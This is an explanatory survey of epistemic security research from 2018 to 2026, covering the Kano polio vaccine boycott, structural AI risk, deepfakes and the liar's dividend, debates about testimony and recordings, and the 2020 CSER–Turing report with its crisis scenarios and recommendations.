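# Epistemic security research and its place in AI risk, 2018 to 2026

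## What epistemic security and structural risk mean

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and judges reliable information. Between 2018 and 2020, a small group of researchers in Britain began to treat damage to that ability as a security problem and to ask whether AI would make it worse. They were concerned with action as much as truth, because a country whose people cannot agree on what is happening may fail to deal with a danger even when it has the means. Something similar happened without AI in northern Nigeria in 2003.

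In July of that year Datti Ahmed, a physician in Kano and the president of the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, called for a halt to polio vaccination. He said he had evidence that the oral vaccine contained anti-fertility substances. Rumours spread that it also contained HIV and was part of an American plot against Muslims. Five northern states suspended the vaccine. Four resumed within a few months, but Kano state did not resume for about a year. Nigerian polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006, according to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013). The disease spread into twenty countries, and controlling the outbreak cost more than $500 million, according to *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009).

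Nigerians did try to settle the matter by testing the vaccine. The federal government and Kano state set up committees of doctors and clerics, which declared it safe after trials in Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. The committees also confirmed traces of two sex hormones, oestrogen and progesterone. According to The Communication Initiative, a development communication network, that finding strengthened the rumour in some communities. Ahmed dismissed results from "interested parties like UNICEF". Ghinai and colleagues describe the history behind the suspicion. During a meningitis outbreak in Kano in 1996, the drug company Pfizer ran a clinical trial, allegedly without a licence, ethical approval or informed consent, and several children died. The court case over the trial began in April 2003, three months before the boycott. Ghinai and colleagues call the doctors, politicians and clerics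 who opposed the vaccine a "counter-epistemic community", meaning a rival set of experts respected by the people whose children needed the drops.

Some people backed the boycott for reasons other than honest doubt about the vaccine. The American ambassador at the time told Kaufmann and Feldbaum that the real issue was northern disaffection with President Obasanjo's government, and Kano's governor belonged to a rival party. It is also unclear why the governor gave in. He faced embarrassment abroad and the prospect of vaccination checks on pilgrims to Mecca, and there may have been a private deal. It seems to have helped that the new doses came from Indonesia, a Muslim country. Nigeria had used Indonesian vaccine for years, so the doses were no safer than before, but they now had a sponsor northern leaders could publicly accept.

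### The definition of 2020

Three institutions backed the work that gave epistemic security its usual definition. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studies dangers that could end or cripple civilisation. The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does defence and security research for the British government.

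*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written after a series of workshops on imagined crises, defines an epistemically secure society as one that can dependably resist threats to "the processes by which reliable information is produced, distributed, acquired and assessed". An epistemic threat is anything that interferes with those processes, such as an influence operation, a loss of trust in experts or extreme polarisation. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a short account of the same project written during the Covid-19 pandemic, explains that epistemic security matters because people are less likely to act together in a crisis when they share no belief about its nature or about whether a proposed response will work.

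The definition concerns processes, so a society can hold a false belief for some time and still count as secure, as long as it has working ways to find the mistake. In Kano, the production of information went fairly well, since the committees did test the vaccine. But assessment broke down, and for most of a year the two sides had no judge whose verdict both would accept.

This is also why epistemic security covers more than misinformation, which is false or misleading content. If somebody had deleted every false sentence about the polio vaccine, the Pfizer trial, the accurate report of hormone traces and the distrust of the federal government would all have remained. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction within misinformation, which can mislead people about particular claims but can also wear away the standards they use to decide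 what counts as true.

GFMD's *Epistemic security*, guidance from the Global Forum for Media Development, treats media freedom, the liberty of journalists to report, as distinct from epistemic security but interdependent with it. A free press can print an accurate story that many readers have no reason to believe. In *Exploring epistemic security*, a December 2022 magazine article, Seger describes epistemic security as "keeping knowledge safe" and emphasizes that people need to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones when truths and falsehoods arrive mixed together.

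Cybersecurity protects computers and networks against intrusion, and the events in Kano involved no hacking. But cybersecurity and epistemic security overlap, because an attacker who corrupts bank records or court files damages what people can know as well as the machines that hold the data. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, therefore treats cybersecurity as a fairly small part of epistemic security, listing it as one of seven areas for government attention, alongside local news and media literacy.

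An idea this broad is hard to define. If a dying local newspaper, a hacked database and an old grievance against a drug company all bear on epistemic security, it is not obvious what doesn't, or how anyone would measure whether a country has more of it this year than last. The amount a society needs also depends on the dangers it faces, a point that *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) later built into a "threshold level". Someone also has to judge what counts as "reliable". A government that tries to secure knowledge may end up protecting its own version of events, and GFMD recommends independent oversight and sunset clauses against misuse of the "security" label. Kano shows that this worry is reasonable. The official view of the vaccine was correct, but an earlier medical intervention had given people grounds to doubt it.

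### Misuse, accident and structure

Meanwhile, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was classifying the ways AI could do harm and studying the institutions and rules that might steer its advanced forms. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda by GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, lists four sources of catastrophe: totalitarian rule that AI makes permanent, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims diverge from human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about. The list includes social manipulation as a tool for would-be dictators, but not the slow loss of agreed facts without a dictator directing it.

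Most analysts at the time used a simpler division between misuse risk, where someone uses an AI system to do harm, and accident risk, where a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (February 2019) that both ideas focus attention on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies for misuse are then to restrict access or punish the culprit, and those for accidents are to hire more careful engineers and build systems that are easier to inspect.

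Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, the risk that a technology changes incentives and surroundings so that harm follows even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of 1914, this helped cause and widen a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons, even though the trains ran as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how large its effect was.

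They also offered a test, which is to estimate how far the risk would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently. If a kinder user or a more patient engineer would have greatly reduced the risk, misuse or accident describes the case well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

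The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows how the test applies to what looks like a plain accident. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

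The answer is less clear here than with the railways. A more stubborn engineer might have left the brake on, and a chief executive who had promised the unit another two years might have removed much of the pressure, so a change in one agent could have mattered a good deal. The structural reading adds that anyone in the engineer's job would have faced that pressure, and that better sensors would not have relieved it.

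Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave five main examples of how AI could affect structure. AI might help a state find its rival's hidden missiles, which would tempt both sides to strike early in a crisis. It might favour attackers over defenders in cyber conflict. It might also favour monopolies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data cheaper to collect and sell. None of these examples concerns damage to shared belief. The article does mention deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, video or audio, but it classes them as misuse because a malicious person could use them for political disruption or phishing.

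That placement is defensible because a forger is an agent with bad motives, but it covers only part of the problem. Once forgery is easy, stopping one forger changes little, and people may begin to doubt genuine recordings. This problem looks structural by the article's own test. One question Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking of any technology is whether it leads "to greater uncertainty or misunderstanding", so their scheme could have included this case, though they left it out.

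The polio boycott is also a fair case for the test, and the result is mixed. Ghinai and colleagues assign a large role to a few prominent men, whose public statements prompted the boycott. On that account, fewer children would have been paralysed if Datti Ahmed had stayed silent. But an emir had already brought his people's fears to a meeting of northern Muslim leaders that month, and the American ambassador believed that politicians gave way to a popular movement they could not control. Both accounts may be right, since popular fear could have made a boycott likely and the men's statements could have set it off.

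### How shared belief came into the argument

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI had imagined a single machine far more intelligent than people. In a 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe asked readers to also think of AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, whose ordinary uses can reshape politics and war. He compared it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to name any one person who could have prevented these by acting better.

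One of the examples briefly covered the subject of this research. He wrote that social media had arguably made political communities more polarised and less grounded in agreed facts, and that hostile states had tried to exploit this. He thought that mass manipulation through psychological profiling, as advertised by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, was not yet possible but might become so. If the advanced democracies grew worse at deliberating, they would also be less likely to shape the development of advanced AI competently.

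He offered this as a possible existential risk factor, a term he took from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A risk factor raises the chance of such a catastrophe indirectly, for example by weakening the response to it. Dafoe compared this to cancer, where someone who wants to reduce deaths may do more good with policies against smoking than by investing in chemotherapy, even though smoking is a less direct cause of death than the tumour.

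A factor that makes many dangers modestly more likely can add more total risk than one that makes a single small danger much more likely. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the part due to nuclear war at about one in a thousand. If, for illustration, poor collective judgement made each danger on his list a tenth more likely, the total would rise by between one and two percentage points, which is more than ten times his figure for nuclear war.

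The figure of a tenth is invented, though, which limits the comparison with smoking. Epidemiologists know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. Dafoe's passage depends on three steps: technology weakens people's attachment to agreed facts, they deliberate worse as a result, and worse deliberation leads to worse decisions about AI. He did not estimate the size of any step, and he qualified the first with "arguably". But he did give a reason to investigate. AI might damage the judgement that democracies would need in order to govern it, so the harm could reinforce itself in a way that monopoly or job loss need not.

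### Whether "structural" adds anything to "incentives"

Some people who found the idea of structural risk helpful also had trouble saying what belonged in it. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argued that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk rather than a separate class of risks. For example, the Uber crash is partly an accident and a flood of machine-written misinformation is partly misuse, but both have structural causes. A category of "structural risks" therefore has "vague boundaries", and there is no good answer to questions such as what share of AI risk is structural.

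They used eroded epistemic security as one of their examples. Language models make mass misinformation cheaper to produce, which gives bad actors more reason to produce it. People then find it harder to trust what they read online, and coordinating responses to global crises becomes more difficult. Some people in this example act maliciously from the start, so it doesn't fit the strict definition of structural risk, in which nobody misuses anything, but it does fit the looser one, in which the structure explains why removing any single culprit would not help much.

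A commenter on the post objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident because, in the commenter's view, the engineers had decided to put looking good above safety. Another comment proposed using the grades of fault that lawyers use, from intent through recklessness and negligence to true accident. One of the post's two writers said that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and had come to see sorting risks by which of these is "mostly" to blame as an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction".

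This complaint about categories seems right, but asking about structural causes still helps investigators decide where to look. It leads them past the misuse or accident at the end of the causal chain to earlier causes that affect many people at once and that no single arrest or software patch will remove. One could accept all of this and still prefer the word "incentives" to "structure."

For epistemic security, however, the word "incentives" is too narrow. The railway timetables did not reward anyone for starting a war, but they shortened the time in which a government could change its mind. Similarly, a reader who can no longer tell a real recording from a forged one may have every incentive to get the answer right but less evidence to go on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about environment as well as incentives, and the study of shared belief most needs their point about environment. Treating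 deepfakes only as misuse naturally leads to policies that limit who may obtain the tools and require research to be reviewed before publication. But if deepfakes also change what everyone else can reasonably believe, somebody has to look after the institutions people rely on to check claims, and an AI developer cannot do that alone.

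## How false information became a security question, 2017 to 2019

Most people who treated false information as a security problem before 2020 had an attacker in mind. Many worked in cybersecurity or defence, and the Russian operations around the 2016 American election were recent. Their views of what an attacker could damage ranged from a single protest to civilisation.

### Cognitive security and truth decay

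In April 2017 Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee about a firefight in Iraq (*Senate Hearing 115-426*). In March 2006 American special forces had killed at least 16 members of a Jaish al-Mahdi death squad and freed a hostage. Within an hour, before the soldiers had reached their base, other militiamen had arranged the bodies to look like men murdered at prayer and published photographs and press releases in Arabic and English. The Americans had filmed the whole operation, but the military took almost three days to respond. An investigation then kept the battalion out of action for a month.

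Computer defences don't help here, because nobody broke into anything. Waltzman called the methods that would help "cognitive security", and illustrated the difference with an example from Russia. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. In December 2011, opponents of the Russian government planned a demonstration and told people to look for instructions on Twitter under the hashtag Triumfalnaya. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with about ten junk messages a second. Twitter kept running, but the organisers' followers could no longer find the instructions, and by Waltzman's account this destroyed the operation. Libicki (2017), in *The Convergence of Information Warfare*, also expected American defence against cyberwar to widen into defence against information warfare, because an attacker with a reason to hack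 usually has no reason to avoid the other methods.

Cognitive security and epistemic security both deal with influence operations, but they have different goals. Waltzman described a continual arms race to influence large groups online and to protect them from influence. A population that believed whatever its government said might resist foreign propaganda very well but be unable to discover the government's mistakes. Cognitive security also does not cover the accurate reports that fed distrust in Kano.

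In 2018, researchers at RAND popularised the term "truth decay" for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in American public life, including growing disagreement about facts and falling trust in sources that people used to respect. The term describes a decline in one country over time, whether or not an attacker caused it. Questions about epistemic security also apply where nothing has declined, for example in a place that never had a source that opposing sides both trusted.

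### Political security and the release of GPT-2

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose lead authors were Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER, treated AI as central to the problem. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. As well as attacks on computers and physical attacks on people, it covers threats to "political security", meaning a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely and to carry out legitimate policies.

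Much of the argument is about labour costs. In phishing, a criminal poses as somebody trustworthy to get money or a password. Cheap attempts rarely work, and the alternative is expensive because a skilled person has to study each victim. AI could do the studying and writing, so an attacker could reach many people and still deceive them well. Brundage and colleagues expected the same of propaganda. A campaign could write individually to each voter in a swing district, or identify the influential members of a network and approach them with bribes or lies.

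Surveillance would become cheaper in the same way. Existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments could not afford to use it efficiently. Software could find the likely leaders of a dissident group or choose which video clips an officer should watch. In one of the report's scenarios, police arrest a man at work because a prediction system flagged him after he ranted online about corruption and bought smoke bombs for a protest.

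Some of the harm does not depend on anyone believing a lie. Attackers might swamp a channel with noise, as in the Russian hashtag case, or make people trust the internet less. The report argued that low trust favours groups that feel shut out of the established media, and authoritarian governments that want to decide what counts as true. It said it was unclear how far political bots had changed anyone's opinion, and judged that methods of authenticating recordings were still ahead of methods of forging them.

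They also considered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They excluded harm that arises when people with no bad intentions interact, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Allan Dafoe, one of the co-authors, took up those threats a year later in an article with Zwetsloot on structural risk. Avin later co-wrote the 2020 report on epistemic security. The project behind that report held a workshop in October 2018.

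Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it. Three of them worked at OpenAI, an American AI company, which took a similar approach in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company initially published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the largest in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, outside researchers had found that readers judged the model's output fairly credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

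This is hard to interpret. Few people may have misused GPT-2 because it still wrote badly, or because propagandists could already hire writers cheaply. But a competent spammer would also have left little evidence, since short machine-written texts are hard to recognise. The delay did give people time to study the model before everyone had it, which was one of OpenAI's aims.

### The liar's dividend

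Readers had long known that anyone can write a false sentence, but they trusted recordings more. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) described what might happen if machine learning made recordings easy to forge too. They expected the ability to spread quickly because it depends mainly on knowledge that academics and companies like to publish, unlike nuclear weapons, which a state can restrict by guarding plutonium.

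Most of the harms described in *Deep Fakes* come from forgeries that people believe, and the worst cases depend on timing. A fake confession that appears the day before an election may sway voters before anyone can refute it. In 2018, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone altered a video of a survivor, Emma González, tearing up a paper target so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. The episode shows what had limited the damage from forgeries until then: the fake was poor, journalists were already watching the story, and the real picture was easy to find. Many people believed the fake anyway, and a forged recording of a private conversation would be harder to refute because there would be no original to find.

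Chesney and Citron also describe a different kind of harm, which they call the liar's dividend. Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake. This excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns about deepfakes, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". Warnings that teach people to doubt recordings without giving them a way to check them may therefore help liars. Political scientists later tested the liar's dividend in experiments.

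Fakes also create a problem for honest people, who may have to prove that they did not do something. Chesney and Citron predicted a market for alibi services, in which people would record their whole lives to refute fakes, with a great loss of privacy for everyone.

### Rini's argument about testimony

The liar's dividend concerns people exposed by a recording. Rini (2019), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings affect what people say even when nobody plays them.

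Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, begins with testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because another person tells you. People could know very little without it. Believing a speaker is reasonable partly because speakers imply that they mean what they say and know what they are talking about. Anyone who often breaks these norms gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, so even people of bad character have a reason to follow them.

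Recordings strengthen that reason. Sometimes they correct a speaker directly, which Rini calls acute correction. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Nixon then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

Rini thinks that passive regulation matters more. A speaker who knows that a phone may have been recording has a reason to be accurate whether or not a recording exists. In May 2017, after dismissing FBI director James Comey, President Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be tapes of their conversations. A month later he admitted that he had none. Rini argues that the possibility of tapes made Comey more believable, since he knew about Nixon's tapes and had presumably chosen his words in case he had been recorded too.

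Rini then explains why a recording can do this when another witness could not. She draws on the philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor, who argues that someone looking at a painting relies on the painter's honesty and skill, whereas looking at a photograph is more like seeing for oneself. Rini once saw a painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had chosen a viewpoint that does not exist. On this view, recordings can keep speakers in check because they do not depend on a speaker's word.

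Deepfakes threaten that independence through what Rini calls backstop crises. She imagines a politician who says something offensive in a television interview over a video link. The politician's staff insist that it was an actor using software to look like the politician. Experts argue for days over lip movements and blinks, and viewers end up believing whatever suits their party. Something similar happened in Gabon in late 2018. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke, and his opponents claimed that a video of him was a deepfake. Rini notes that it was still unclear whether they were right, but that the video unsettled the country's politics either way.

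After enough of these episodes, people would trust a recording no more than they trust whoever supplied it. Speakers would worry less about being contradicted by a recording and take less care to be accurate, so listeners would have less reason to believe strangers. This would ultimately weaken ordinary testimony, including testimony about events that nobody filmed.

Rini argues that fake video could undermine the authority of recordings in a way that Photoshop did not, because video feels more real than a still picture. Machine learning could also flood the public with fakes and produce them on demand. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had caught it. Journalists quickly found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could then have faked them so fast. Rini adds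 that photographs may have kept some of their authority only because video was there to check them.

She also considers the view that people trusted recordings too much in the first place. She replies that nobody alive grew up judging testimony without recordings, and that nineteenth-century habits might not suit a world of instant communication.

Rini's argument is weakest on how much recordings regulate testimony. She suspects that false testimony has become much rarer since recording became widespread, but she offers no measurements. Most people have carried a video camera for less than twenty years, and before that they relied on one another's word. Waltzman's story from Iraq also shows that a recording doesn't help correct false beliefs while it stays in an army's files.

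### The long history of faked photographs

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, argues that recordings have always depended on trust in people, so they never had the independence that Rini's argument needs. He compares them with instruments. A thermometer reading is only as good as the work of the people who designed and maintain the thermometer, even though reading one seems to involve trusting nobody. Someone who believes a news photograph likewise relies on photographers and editors who treat faking as misconduct and punish it. Some cheating has always occurred in this practice and deepfakes add more, so they should reduce trust by degrees rather than change its nature. Habgood-Coote also suggests that witnesses can check one another, in which case testimony may not need an outside check at all.

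Much of his case is historical. Nineteenth-century photographers combined separate negatives of land and sky because their materials could not capture both at once. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of customers with ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert posed actors in Paris, pasted the heads of real revolutionaries onto them and sold the results as pictures of atrocities by the Commune. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American war, and an editor wrote that "everybody" faked.

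Doctored pictures became less common after the 1930s, though no detection device ended the practice. By the late 1890s American journalists had begun to use "fake" as an insult, and news photographers came to stake their professional standing on not faking. A video can also deceive without being forged. In his evidence to the U.S. Senate, Waltzman described a 2013 case from India in which somebody posted a real video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that falsely identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslims. The killings had not happened in India, but it took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed.

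Other parts of the reply are weaker. Habgood-Coote stressed that convincing deepfakes took skill and large collections of images, and pointed to the crude fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin that appeared in 2022. The tools have since become far better and easier to use. He also listed Rini, Chesney and Citron among the writers drawn to technical solutions, although all three doubted that detection would solve the problem. Rini thought that even with a reliable detector, corrections would lag behind fakes as they spread online.

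The history counts heavily against a collapse of testimony, because people kept believing one another through decades of widespread photographic fraud. Rini's sharp line between seeing and being told also looks hard to defend. But passive regulation, in which the possibility of being recorded deters lying, can survive without that line. A liar's risk of exposure is the chance that a recording exists multiplied by the chance that other people will accept it. To use invented figures, if those chances were 40 and 90 per cent, the risk would be 36 per cent. If deepfakes cut acceptance to 50 per cent, the risk would fall to 20 per cent. Lying could therefore become more attractive while many people still believed what they saw on video.

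Rini's point about the harms of the transition is also well supported, including by Habgood-Coote's own history. The norm against faking took decades to form, and it worked on people who had an employer and a reputation to lose, which people who post anonymously often don't. Rini notes that phone videos have let Black Americans show police brutality to a public that did not believe them. If people come to trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who made it, those who are already disbelieved would lose the most during the transition.

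### Information warfare as a threat to civilisation

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, warned in 2019 that online tools which exploit human thinking undermine people's ability to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, according to Global News' *Doomsday Clock 2019* (2019). He was speaking at the news conference for the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Lin sits on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Clock.

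Information warfare therefore multiplies other dangers, much like the risk factor that Dafoe described a year later. In the *Bulletin* that June, Lin (2019) argued that it had "also become an existential threat in its own right". He feared a "global information dystopia" in which the pillars of democratic self-government (logic, truth and reality) would be shattered and anti-Enlightenment values would undermine civilisation "as we know it".

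The multiplier claim is as plausible as Dafoe's, but neither has been measured. The stronger claim needs a reason to think the damage would be worldwide and permanent. Human societies existed for thousands of years without democracy or the Enlightenment, so losing both would be a disaster but wouldn't necessarily end civilisation. The loss might still count as existential if people could never recover them, for instance because the surveillance that Brundage and colleagues described kept the new rulers in power. In 2021, Lin told a congressional subcommittee that information warfare was an existential threat to American society and democracy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021). That claim is narrower and easier to defend, because a democracy can fail while the people in it survive.

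## The Turing and Cambridge workshops and their 2020 report

The research that gave epistemic security its usual definition also began by studying attackers. In October 2018 Shahar Avin led an Epistemic Security Workshop that CSER organised with the Alan Turing Institute. CSER told its management board that the workshop looked at how existing and expected advances in machine learning were changing the threat from propaganda. That year Avin had been presenting *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* to officials, including some at the UK Cabinet Office, and the workshop's subject was close to what that report called political security.

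Two more workshops followed in November 2018 and January 2019, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019). All three took place before Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on structural risk in February 2019, so the Cambridge researchers can't have got the subject from it, though they did discuss their ideas with GovAI at some point.

By the time the report came out on 14 October 2020, its subject had widened to how a democracy can make well-informed decisions in time and then act on them together. Seger and colleagues considered "internal vulnerabilities" as well as outside threats, and distinguished "adversaries", who damage collective decisions on purpose, from "blunderers", who do so by mistake. A health ministry's honest error can delay the response to an epidemic as much as a hoax can, but a law against propaganda would deal only with the hoax.

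Dstl's role is only roughly known. In late 2018 CSER listed Dstl among the partners it had gained or kept through its recent workshops. In a later account of the project, CSER named itself and Dstl as the organisers of the sessions that produced the crisis scenarios. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes the methods used, red-teaming and scenario mapping, as "routinely employed in national security settings", so Dstl may have supplied some of the technique.

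The participants were professionals with an interest in false information, information technology or crisis response. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, attended some of the earlier sessions. Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon wrote the 112-page report. CSER had planned to publish papers from its 2018 workshops during 2019. Because of the delay, the report, which studied hypothetical crises, came out during the COVID-19 pandemic.

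### Six scenarios and a map

CSER's reason for studying crises was that weaknesses in the way a society handles information are hard to see when life is calm. The organisers and participants developed six together:

- a global health crisis
- an economic collapse
- a fake news campaign run by a state
- a character assassination
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which ordinary people can no longer tell truth from fiction presented as truth

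These differ in kind. An epidemic or a bank failure can start without anyone lying, and information matters because it affects how people respond. A character assassination has a single victim, but it could do wide damage if the victim were, say, the only scientist both political parties trusted. Epistemic babble is more a lasting condition than an event. It resembles the future Regina Rini feared, in which people can no longer settle disputes with a recording.

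For each scenario, the group identified the people and organisations involved, looked for weak points in how information was produced and exchanged, and worked out how someone might interfere. Part of this was red-teaming, or working through a scenario from the adversary's point of view. This shifts the focus from whether the official message is clear, which defenders tend to ask, to whom the public would believe instead.

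They then drew the results as systems maps. On the map for the health crisis, adversaries are red and the groups trying to end the crisis are blue. Green marks the general public and other interest groups, such as the people affected by the disease. Lines show how the red and blue groups affect each other's work and how both influence the green ones. Yellow marks the places where somebody could intervene.

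Suppose, for example, that a new virus is spreading and a company is selling a useless herbal cure. On such a map, the company and the accounts it pays to praise the cure are red, the health ministry and the laboratory that counts cases are blue, and families are green, as is an immigrant community that rumours blame for the outbreak. The laboratory informs the ministry, which briefs the newspapers, which reach most families. But the immigrants get their news from a radio station in their own language, which the ministry has never contacted, while the company advertises everywhere, including on that station.

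The drawing makes it obvious that no line connects the ministry to the radio station, and that gap should be marked in yellow. The red side has weak points too. The company depends on an advertising network and a payment processor, so the government could ask either to drop it. Before recommending that, the analyst should follow the lines again, because the company might tell its customers that the government is suppressing the cure, which could win it more believers than it lost.

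The colours sort people by what they are trying to do, so they do not fit blunderers well. A ministry that gives bad advice is still trying to end the crisis, so it stays blue, and anyone who looks for the source of trouble only among the red groups would miss it. CSER lists false claims about face coverings among the things that slowed the response to Covid-19, but some of the confusion came from officials. In early 2020 several governments told healthy people not to wear masks, then reversed the advice within months.

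### Weaknesses that recurred

Four themes recurred across the scenarios. CSER blamed the widespread use of modern communication technologies for making many of them worse. That category is broad, and some of the problems come from the internet and would exist without machine learning.

One theme is that adversaries and blunderers can interfere with decisions more easily than before. A person with a false story once had to get it past an editor or pay to print it, but the internet now lets anyone post it to an audience of millions for free. AI also makes such stories cheaper to produce, as Brundage and colleagues had argued in 2018, because software can write many versions of a story or forge a recording to go with it. AI makes less difference to blunderers, since a worried parent needs only a phone to forward a false rumour about a vaccine.

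Scarce attention is another. People have roughly as many hours in the day as they had in 1990, but far more to read. Someone who reads 100 items a day, picked at random from 1,000, has a one in ten chance of seeing an important notice. With 10,000 items, the chance is one in a hundred. In practice people don't choose at random, so publishers compete to be chosen, and a publisher may have to trade some accuracy for a more exciting headline. People call this competition an attention economy. A health ministry is at a disadvantage because its most useful messages, such as a change in a clinic's opening hours, are dull.

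Most of this comes from the abundance of information, and newspapers printed sensational stories long before computers. AI matters in two ways. Machine learning systems choose what appears in social media feeds, and if they learn to pick whatever holds people's attention, they increase the reward for exciting content. Text generators can also add to the amount of text people have to sort through.

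CSER also describes insular communities that form quickly online, reject information that challenges their views, and persist. People whose neighbours all disagreed with them once had few ways to find allies, but online they can find the few thousand others who think as they do. Members who raise doubts then leave or get thrown out, and those who remain hear mostly agreement. As belonging to the group becomes part of who they are, accepting an outsider's correction feels more like disloyalty, and the groups grow further apart. Recommendation systems may speed this up by introducing like-minded people, but the mechanism needs only a way to find allies and a way to exclude critics. In 2003, a community in northern Nigeria rejected outside evidence with very little internet. It also had good reason to distrust drug companies, which people can easily overlook when they call a group insular.

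The difficulty of judging sources is the theme that depends most on AI. CSER blames this on recommendation algorithms and natural language processing (software that handles or produces human language). Humans have evolved techniques for deciding when to trust others, according to The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022). A buyer at a market, for example, can look at the seller and ask the neighbours about him. A feed removes many of these cues, because a newspaper's report and a stranger's invention appear in the same typeface, and the reader may not know why either was shown. Language models remove another cue by writing fluently, since clumsy writing used to be a useful, if unfair, sign of a scam.

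When the Cambridge group discussed AI in 2018 and 2019, recommendation systems were already used by billions of people, but text generators were still mostly a forecast. The four themes are also claims about the direction of change, such as that judging sources has become harder, and don't include estimates of its size. Researchers did most of the measuring later.

### Seven recommendations

Seger and colleagues wrote mainly for governments and presented their seven recommendations as areas where more research and money would help. Three of the recommendations deal directly with what people publish and read.

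CSER recommends that governments deter the spread of unsupported, fabricated or false information, for example by penalising people who knowingly spread it and fining news organisations that skip a minimum of fact-checking. Only the fact-checking rule would reach blunderers, who honestly believe the false stories they spread, and only those who work for a news organisation.

Readers also need help to identify trustworthy sources. The report's example is a certificate for publishers and platforms that are "epistemically responsible", meaning they have done everything practicable to distribute true and well-founded information. This fits the definition of epistemic security, which concerns processes, so a certified newspaper could still print something false if it had checked properly. Readers may not see the difference, though, and a certificate that makes them trust a newspaper more will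 also make them more likely to believe its mistakes.

The report also discusses signal boosting, which means making reliable information that people need for a decision more visible. It calls for methods that do this in an "asymmetric manner", meaning that they help true claims more than false ones. Advertising is symmetric because it works about as well for a quack as for a hospital. The report takes its models from professions that have long had to sort true claims from false ones. Scientists repeat experiments, journalists check facts, courts set thresholds for evidence, and intelligence analysts review the quality of each other's work. False claims can pass these tests, but they should pass less often than true ones. The tests are also slow, which is a problem in an emergency.

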